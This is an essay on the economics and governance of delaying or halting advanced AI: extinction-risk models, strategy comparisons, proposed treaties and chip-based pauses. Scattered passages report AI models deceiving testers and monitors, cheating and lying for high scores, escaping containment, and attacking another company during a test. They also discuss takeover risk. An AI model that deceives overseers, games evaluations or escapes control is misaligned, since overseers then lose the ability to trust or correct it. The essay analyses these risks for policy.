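Binder's model counts all safe futures as equally good. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023; journal version 2024) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in order to become richer. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans today value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption, so a 1% chance of losing it is as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop using the AI when it is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

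When they reach that point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. In Jones's units, life today is then worth 6 and life with infinite wealth only 7.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
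|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% of consumption and people shouldn't use the AI at all, for any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. His results also suggest that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

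In Jones's second model, society gambles on AI once. AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and it may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
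| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Extra wealth soon stops improving people's lives, but extra years don't lose their value in the same way.

Jones then gives future generations more weight by lowering the discount rate. If AI brings infinite wealth but no fall in deaths, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. This apparent case for haste on behalf of future generations depends on the birth rate staying the same, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. With so little discounting, the future with AI becomes about 11 times as valuable as the future without it, so a 1 in 11 chance of getting it is enough. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds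 that doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

The 91% figure depends on the choice being now or never. If people could have the same longer lives after a 39-year wait, at a launch risk of 1%, someone who barely discounts the future would lose little by waiting and gain a great deal of safety. So Jones's result is a reason not to give up superintelligence for good, but a poor reason to hurry. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) adds pauses to Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the table of best pauses. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some cases.

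### When standing still is the danger

A long wait looks attractive in these models partly because the background risk stays the same whatever people do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this risk depend on the level of technology. Each level carries a yearly risk of catastrophe, and faster progress means fewer years at each level. Suppose a dangerous stretch takes 100 years to pass through at today's pace and carries a risk of 0.2% a year, for a total risk of about 18%. At double the pace, the stretch takes 50 years and the total risk is about 10%.

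Stagnation would leave humanity stuck at a risky stage of development. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe stays at 0.1%, the chance of one is 63% over a thousand years and over 99% over five thousand. Going back to a safer age wouldn't help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924, so that humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

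The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar case in the stagnation chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks growth could stall because new ideas are getting harder to find and populations may shrink. A civilisation that stalls when it can build terrible weapons but can't yet defend against them remains in danger for as long as the stall lasts. MacAskill compares it to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if they stay where they are. AI that can do research might prevent such a stall, so giving it up permanently could be dangerous too.

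All this assumes that more advanced technology will eventually be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises with technology at first and then falls. They call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution. The pattern requires γ to be above 1. Otherwise, even a government with the best policy never spends enough on safety, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run.

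In their simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Suddenly jumping ahead by ten years of growth raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By comparison, the first ten years of waiting in Binder's example cut the launch risk from 50% to 18%. Even a slight safety gain from delaying superintelligence can therefore easily outweigh the harm from ten years of slower progress.

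Three of the paper's assumptions matter most for AI. One is that progress speeds up in all fields together, including those that make people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of growth. Faster growth can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. Alignment research may partly follow such a schedule if it needs years of human thought that more computing power can't replace.

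Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume at first that danger comes from living with a technology, not from developing it. If each invention is instead a single gamble with the same odds at any speed, going faster doesn't change the total risk, and stopping before the worst gamble lowers it. Jones treats AI as this kind of risk. If hurrying development makes it more dangerous, slowing down may help. Even then, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes faster growth more likely to lower the total risk, but they say other plausible models would probably give a different answer.

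The Kuznets curve also depends on governments responding sensibly to danger. Commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum post about an early version of the paper, Carl Shulman argued that fear of rivals can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Another commenter asked why many of the graphs covered hundreds of years, when most discussions of AI risk look 20 to 100 years ahead. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that society may fix an AI's values before recognising the danger, and so never take the safety measures the curve requires. Governments might learn from a century of nuclear near misses, but they may be unable to correct a mistake with superintelligence.

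In a 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. This is a strong argument against stopping technological progress as a whole, but a weaker one against slowing frontier AI for a few years, because medicine, energy and defences against pandemics could keep improving.

### Learning before adopting

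Delay can also show how dangerous a technology is, even if it doesn't make the technology safer. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back.

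In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous at first, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, this chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Half of the sectors that adopt the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. By their formula, no sector should adopt it for roughly the first 18 years.

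If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. Faster growth justifies slower adoption only when the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

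Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on the technology's use or a temporary ban in the sectors where it could do the most harm. A society could then use AI for translation, say, years before using it to run the power grid.

The case for a long wait assumes that people learn about the technology at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favour trying the technology in a few sectors first. Bostrom's advice to build superintelligence quickly and pause before launch also relies on people learning more by working with the technology. But his approach is riskier if the system can escape while researchers are studying it, because an escaped superintelligence might bring down the whole economy, while a failed trial in one sector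 leaves the rest standing.

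## Is the good path narrow? Choosing when experts disagree about the danger

The models in the last two sections require an estimate of how dangerous a launch would be, and experts disagree widely about it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI drives humanity extinct from 40–50% to 5–8%. In November, Paul Christiano, who co-invented a key training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The two men were estimating different things, but a government that believed Dalrymple would be unlikely to choose the same policy as one that believed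 Christiano.

A government can pick a course and correct it later if many courses end well, but if the good path is narrow, it first has to find out which experts are right about the danger.

### Three strategies and two unknowns

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024) compares three broad strategies. In cooperative development, several developers build AI under shared rules and use it to strengthen defences, such as cybersecurity and protection against new viruses, before dangerous systems spread. In strategic advantage, one country or a small alliance tries to build aligned AI first and stay ahead. In a global moratorium, countries jointly slow or stop developing AI beyond a certain level of capability, usually with a plan to resume.

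The best choice depends on how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. Martin and colleagues rate the difficulty of alignment from 1 to 10. At 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. At 4 to 7, experimental methods, such as probes that read a model's internal states, would work. At 8 to 10, alignment requires a fundamentally new approach or is impossible. Their preferences are roughly as follows.

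| Time until transformative AI | Alignment easy (1–3) | Moderately hard (4–7) | Very hard (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

Cooperative development works best when there is plenty of time, because aligned systems have to spread through the economy before they can protect it. When time is short, the incentive to race is too strong. Strategic advantage allows faster decisions and copes better with hostile rivals, but it can start an arms race or even a war, since a nuclear power might attack first if it feared that a rival's AI would destroy its ability to retaliate. If alignment is nearly impossible, a moratorium is the only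 strategy left, because any system would turn against people no matter who built it. A moratorium also becomes attractive when alignment is easier but transformative AI is extremely close, since society has had no time to prepare for misuse.

The table records judgments, not measurements. It also assumes that each strategy is feasible, although Martin and colleagues think cooperative development would be the easiest to achieve and a moratorium the hardest. A failed moratorium could be much worse than none if it slowed the most careful developers but not the others.

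Since 2024 the world has probably moved into the top row. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. If he is right, cooperative development is already too slow under this scheme. The choice between trying to win and trying to stop then depends on how hard alignment is, the question experts dispute most.

### A worked choice

Suppose a government must choose between cooperative development and a moratorium. On an invented scale of outcomes, 0 is a catastrophe and 100 is transformative AI arriving soon and safely.

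| Strategy | Alignment easy | Alignment hard |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | 90 | 20 |
| Moratorium | 70 | 50 |

Let p be the probability that alignment is hard. Cooperative development is worth 90 − 70p points on average and the moratorium 70 − 20p. The two are equal when p is 40%, so the government should cooperate below that figure and stop above it. The threshold is below one half because an unnecessary moratorium loses 20 points, while continuing when alignment is hard loses 30. The government only needs to know whether p is above or below 40%, but experts who disagree as much as Dalrymple and Christiano may not be able to tell it even that.

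Now suppose the government starts with cooperative development and, if alignment turns out to be hard, gets a warning and switches to a moratorium. Starting the moratorium late loses 5 points, leaving 45 instead of 50. The next table compares this plan with some others when p is 40%.

| Plan | Alignment easy | Alignment hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either strategy, with no revision | 90 or 70 | 20 or 50 | 62 |
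| Cooperate, with a reliable warning | 90 | 45 | 72 |
| Cooperate, with a warning that comes half the time | 90 | 32.5 | 67 |
| Moratorium, lifted if alignment proves easy | 80 | 50 | 68 |

If the warning is reliable, the chance to revise is worth 10 points. Cooperation then beats a permanent moratorium unless p is above 80%, and a revisable one unless p is above 67%. With the unreliable warning, the revisable moratorium wins if p is above 36%. The chance to revise therefore favours carrying on only if warning signs appear in time. A misaligned system that behaves well under testing would not produce those signs.

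Some strategies are also easier to leave than others. Martin and colleagues think that cooperative development could turn into a moratorium through gradually stricter controls. A moratorium could also turn into cooperative development, though ending it suddenly might set off a dangerous race. A bid for strategic advantage is much harder to reverse, because it destroys the trust that any later agreement would need. They suggest defaulting to cooperative development under uncertainty, where circumstances allow it.

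A government can change course only if it has the means to do so. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery to halt AI development on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want the world to halt development, but they argue that people who doubt the need for this should also want the ability to do it. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for building government capacity before anyone knows exactly what transformative AI will do.

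Barnett and Scher rate a halt as low in risk of losing control, misuse and war, and medium in risk of locking in a bad regime. They rate a race led by the US government as high in all of these risks except misuse. These ratings partly depend on their position in the dispute. They consider loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon, which in effect puts p close to 100%.

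### How much political will there is

The example also assumes that a government can impose a moratorium once it wants one. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by the political will they require, and adds a Plan E for a world with almost none.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years, with AI abilities growing slowly |
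| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly indifferent | A little computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Under Plan C, a company would use its few months to make AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the safety work, even if the result was untidy. This advice makes sense only if partial efforts help a good deal, because a company with three months to spare would achieve almost nothing on a path that allowed no mistakes.

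Scarce political will can also change the choice in the worked example. Suppose p is 60%, so a moratorium is worth 58 points and cooperative development 48. A failed moratorium, which holds back only careful developers, might be worth 60 if alignment is easy and 10 if it is hard, or 30 on average. Attempting a moratorium is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 64%. Two people who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about attempting a moratorium because one of them thinks China would never sign.

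### A small target

The discussion so far has treated success as avoiding catastrophe. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how good the future is likely to be if humanity survives. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach. In their view, very few futures would meet this standard unless people deliberately aimed for it.

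They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with almost no war, pollution or animal suffering. This society could still lose most of its potential value through a mistake that its inhabitants never notice. They might treat conscious digital beings as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. They might misunderstand wellbeing and fill the world with blissful machines that have no friendships or knowledge. If a larger population of happy people is better, staying in one solar system would forgo nearly all of that potential value.

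In a toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One bad factor can therefore ruin the whole future, as chronic pain can ruin a life in which everything else goes well. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.03, while one better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that higher value.

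This result comes almost entirely from multiplying the factors. If the same five factors are averaged, about 69% of futures reach half the value of a one-in-a-thousand future. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore look to moral theory for a reason to think that value behaves like a product. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a mostly great future must use most of the reachable universe in close to the best possible way. If value is capped across the whole universe, humanity's small part still counts in proportion to its size. The target becomes large only on a view that caps humanity's own contribution and lets good things offset bad ones before applying the cap. They find that view implausible, though it may be closer to how most people think.

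Even if they are right, a small target differs from a narrow path between two disasters, because missing the target may still lead to a common-sense utopia, which Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves describe as wonderful in absolute terms. On their scale, if that utopia has less than half the value of the best future, a coin flip between the best future and extinction is better than having the utopia for certain, a conclusion few people would accept. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* objects that the model has no futures worse than extinction, although they are easy to imagine. Adding them would make missing the target more serious, and the situation more like the narrow path Harris warns about.

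When it comes to the timing of AI, the argument mostly affects how people should use a delay. Ten years of alignment research would make AI obey its developers, but they wouldn't learn from it how to treat digital minds or divide up the galaxy.

A plan can be narrow even if the world tolerates mistakes. If it requires eight independent conditions to hold, and each has a 90% chance, the plan works only 43% of the time. Three independent safeguards that each work 60% of the time succeed 94% of the time if any one of them is enough. But safeguards against AI may not be independent. A model that can deceive its testers may also deceive the people who monitor it after release, in which case three safeguards protect little better than one.

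### Resilience without a forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, rather than through a single dangerous transition. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings, jobs and methods, which took about 40 years. They expect hospitals, banks and courts to adopt AI slowly too, and they expect a system that misreads instructions to fail in small tasks long before anyone trusts it with large ones.

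Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero. They also reject calculations like the one above, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate p and forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. A government that refuses to name a probability could instead choose the policy whose worst possible mistake is smallest. In the example this is the moratorium, which loses at most 20 points, while cooperation can lose 30. But the points are guesses as well, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that for some policies we don't even know whether the effect would be good or bad.

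They also don't think governments can simply compromise between the two views. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it concentrates power and makes everyone depend on the same few systems. Publishing models openly has the opposite effects. They therefore start with policies that help in either case, such as early warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also recommend some measures that could make a superintelligence harder to control, including open releases, provided that governments get better at changing course. They are therefore also betting on a forecast, though less heavily than they accuse others of doing.

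The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but thinks that AI's risks are abnormal. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they concede that an attacker needn't wait for offices to reorganise. They base their case against restrictions on the balance between attack and defence instead. They argue that rivals can match the best models within months, so restricting access gains little time, which governments should use to protect hospitals, power grids and laboratories that make DNA to order. A cheaper way to train models would defeat a policy that relied on restriction alone. This is a good argument for resilience as a complement to a slowdown. It shows that a slowdown is an inadequate defence against criminals, but it applies much less to a system that escapes from the company that built it.

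### Repair by repair

Other optimists expect very capable AI soon but think developers can make it safe through trial and error. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, in a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *Nicholas Decker In Hell*. Engineers, he says, find metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections and move on to the next problem, without a grand theory of why planes crash. Decker sees no point in the long period of alignment research in AI 2040's Plan A, because he thinks researchers learn little without working with the systems themselves.

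Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that errors might be survivable because models improve smoothly and are expensive to train. He therefore expects that no single new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone, and that people can fail many times and still recover (quoted in Transformer). On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic has described a procedure for correcting errors in which staff audit a model several times during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. If the same failure keeps coming back, they change the plan.

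Alexander replies with a story. Slow, dim demons enslave a clever man and beat him whenever he errs or tries to escape, until he learns to behave. They then plan to clone him and a dozen or so of his friends a million times each and make the clones far stronger, without worrying about a revolt. But they have only seen how he acts while he is weak. Aviation also has an advantage that AI may lack, because people are left to investigate after every plane crash.

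The total risk depends on whether repairs keep up with growing abilities. Suppose developers build eight generations of AI, and the first carries a 2% risk of an irreversible disaster. If repairs cut the risk by 30% with each generation, the total risk is about 6%. If growing abilities raise it by 30% each time, the total is about 39%. The first few generations would look much alike in both cases, probably with no disaster.

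### Evidence from 2026

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Three AI Pills* (2026) that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do. This year's evidence on that question has supported people who expect fast progress. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio is sceptical, noting that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public.

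Faster progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculated in September that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple loop where each gain produces another a fifth as large, the total is 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …, or 1.25 times the original gain. The total grows without limit only if each gain produces another at least as large. Naam's result and METR's can both be true, but the loop should strengthen as AI takes over more of the research. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list two case studies from August in which agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, but these are weak evidence about the stronger models released since.

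Narayanan has become more guarded about this point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main limits on its power lie outside the system. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs. He still thinks that no achievement in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. The economic data Thompson cited in the spring, which showed unemployment below 5% and average growth, fit that view.

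The Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, which locates AI's risks in deployment. OpenAI's models attacked another company during an internal test, and one of them had not been released. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the models didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for total control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, and argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies. The two readings disagree about motive, but on both, the speed of development inside laboratories matters even before anyone deploys the result. The incident also counts against the most extreme form of the narrow path, because a serious containment failure did little damage and changed how the industry behaved.

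Evidence about whether fixes work is the most useful for deciding between these views, and it is mixed. Christiano reports that models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Researchers can test fixes directly by deliberately training small misaligned models and checking whether a fix removes the fault or only hides it. If fixes keep working as models become more capable, Decker's comparison with aviation will look more convincing. If stronger models increasingly learn to hide the fault, developers will have to slow down before they get a warning that would persuade everyone.

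## Halting development for ten years or more

If repairs mostly teach AI systems to hide their faults, a pause of a year or two may be too short to find a better method. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want governments to halt the development of more capable AI for a decade or more. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year halt, and more advanced AI might have saved some of them. Yet if the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's rule gives a best wait of about nine years for people alive now, and Binder's gives about 39 years for humanity as a whole. A long halt can therefore be the correct path, but only if safety keeps improving during the halt and development resumes afterwards.

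### Twenty years without superintelligence

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (October 2024) sets out how governments could keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. Its premise is that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people.

In Phase 0, which ControlAI calls Safety, countries immediately pass laws and set up regulators. The laws ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can escape the computers their operators confine them to, and systems whose abilities nobody can bound in advance. Licensing keeps general-purpose AI from becoming superhuman. Most of these rules were precautions in 2024, but today they would forbid things that have already happened, since AI does a growing share of AI research and OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July.

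Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that rivalry between countries or a single rogue developer can't undermine the national laws. Phase 2, Flourishing, prepares for development to resume. AI developers now learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas an engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will carry before anyone uses it. ControlAI wants scientists to learn how to measure and predict intelligence, and engineers to design systems that are safe from the start. Transformative AI under human control would come after that.

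Phase 2 is ControlAI's answer to stagnation, a period in which it hopes, among other things, to end disease and extreme poverty. But while the ban should hold for 20 years, the science could take much longer. Researchers have no comparable project on which to base an estimate, and the law would forbid them to build the systems they most need to understand.

National laws alone also can't sustain a halt for 20 years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Phase 0 therefore gains little time unless Phase 1 follows quickly.

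### A treaty on training and research

Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted the treaty that such a halt would need. It limits the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

| Computation | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
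| Training below 10²² FLOP | Legal without approval |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |

The upper limit is deliberately low. It would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead. They also want a margin for better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computation.

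To enforce the limits, governments would have to bring every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, into facilities open to inspection within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A group of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so smaller groups outside the system would be of little use to anyone trying to evade the limits. Owners could keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are.

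Inspectors would watch the chips continuously, using cameras, power measurements and reruns of the work operators declare. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. Similar arrangements exist for nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial plant.

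An Executive Council would govern the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Other countries could join the treaty and use AI chips under supervision. Treaty members would refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out, and could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupt a project heading for superintelligence.

The treaty also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make violations harder to detect. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

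Scher and colleagues try to avoid stagnation by leaving existing AI in use. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people could keep running them. Companies could also develop AI for particular purposes, such as driving or medicine, and could get permission to exceed the limits if the system was safe. The halt would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. They leave the exact conditions for ending it open, but suggest requiring an alignment research field with years of successes, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project.

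These conditions may be very hard to meet. Experts whose estimates of the danger differ as widely as Dalrymple's and Christiano's won't easily reach a consensus, and alignment researchers would have to prove their methods without the powerful systems those methods are meant for. The United States and China must also both consent to any lasting increase in the training limits, so either could prolong the halt after the other thought it safe to continue. The country that wanted to continue could then only withdraw, which would probably restart the race.

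Progress since 2025 has also weakened one of the draft's assumptions. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running, but they warned that once models were, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training. METR now attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes one way to control use, in which software checks every prompt and answer for signs of banned research. Because a model needs few chips to run, this gives strong assurance only if it covers nearly all AI chips. A treaty that began by limiting a few giant training runs would then also involve screening a large part of the world's conversations with AI.

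### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the proposal in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The pause would last perhaps ten years, long enough to count as a halt.

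Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the weights. Today's AI chips can do both. Under the proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make inference-only chips, which restrict some of the operations that training requires. Manufacturers could set these chips to run only models that had passed safety tests, or could build one approved model's weights into the circuit.

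Governments could impose this change because so few companies can make advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. According to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion piece in Mint by three of the paper's authors, one machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists further bottlenecks. Only three firms produce the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the process of packaging them with that memory. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. China has come closest to making everything at home, but Fithian thinks it still has far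 to go.

Existing AI services would continue, and might become cheaper to run. Chips built to run a single model already exist, but they are a poor investment while companies replace their best models every few months. If nobody could train a replacement, such a chip would stay useful for years. Companies would then have a commercial reason to buy the hardware that the halt requires.

The old chips would remain a danger until the new ones replaced them. Governments would have to count the old chips, and the owners would have to show that they weren't using them for training. Fithian thinks most are easy to find, since a business that spends $10 million on computers usually reports the purchase to the tax authorities. He also points out that a violator would need a lot of hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, probably for four to six months. Someone who wanted to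 train a model well beyond it would have to run an even larger operation while disguising its purpose.

A promise not to train new models depends on the intentions of whoever made it, and a new government or chief executive can abandon it overnight. Someone who owns only inference chips would have to restart production of training chips and build new data centres before they could resume training, which would take years and be visible to rivals. MIRI's treaty would delay a restart much less, because it lets countries keep chips that can train models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but think monitoring makes it tolerable and destroying the chips would cost too much.

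However, the protection would be weakest in the first years, when nearly all AI chips could still train models and the halt would rely on inspections and promises, just as the treaty does. It would strengthen as the old chips wore out or were retired. It also couldn't stop the United States and its allies from making training chips again, because they control the factories and would still have the machines.

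The *Mint* piece addresses stagnation by letting people use approved models and suggests international "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for work they declared openly. This would keep most of the benefits AI offers now but few of those that further development could bring. A model built into a circuit also can't learn from new discoveries, and engineers who found a dangerous flaw in it might have to replace the chip.

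A more flexible alternative is to let some training continue and check that it stays within agreed limits. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying almost entirely on a system that can only confirm that no training is happening. Checking permitted training is technically harder, but a country with the tools to do it has options between a complete stop and no limits. AI 2040's Plan A would start with inference alone and add verified training later, because it aims to reach superintelligence around 2040 rather than postpone it further.

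### Better tools and smarter people

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggests another way to get the benefits of AI without superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) distinguishes three properties of AI: autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Aguirre thinks AI becomes uncontrollable when one system combines all three at a human level or above, and that developers should keep building systems with only one or two. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. He would enforce this separation with limits on computation, strict legal liability for systems that combine the three properties, and safety rules that tighten as risk increases.

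If specialised tools can deliver much of the medical progress expected from superintelligence, a long halt means giving up much less. In Bostrom's model, for example, a large fall in the death rate made the best pause several times longer. Tools that detect new viruses or repair insecure software would also reduce the background risk.

The boundary is harder to maintain than it was in early 2025. A programmer can turn a general chatbot into an autonomous agent without retraining it, by letting it use a computer and run for hours. Aguirre's proposed limit on training, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. By a rough calculation, 100,000 H100s working at half speed for five months perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and newer chips are several times faster. GPT-6 Astra's training therefore probably reached or passed Aguirre's limit. His plan would now require companies to give up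 abilities they already sell.

Some supporters of a halt, including Yudkowsky and Soares, want to use the time to make humans more intelligent, so that cleverer researchers can solve alignment. The usual proposal is to select or edit embryos. A child born in the first year of a halt would be ten years old at the end of the hardwired pause and 20 at the end of ControlAI's ban, still too young for a research career. Unless scientists found a way to enhance adults, enhancement could therefore contribute only to a halt of about 30 years, and it does little to support the ten-year proposals.

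### Better algorithms

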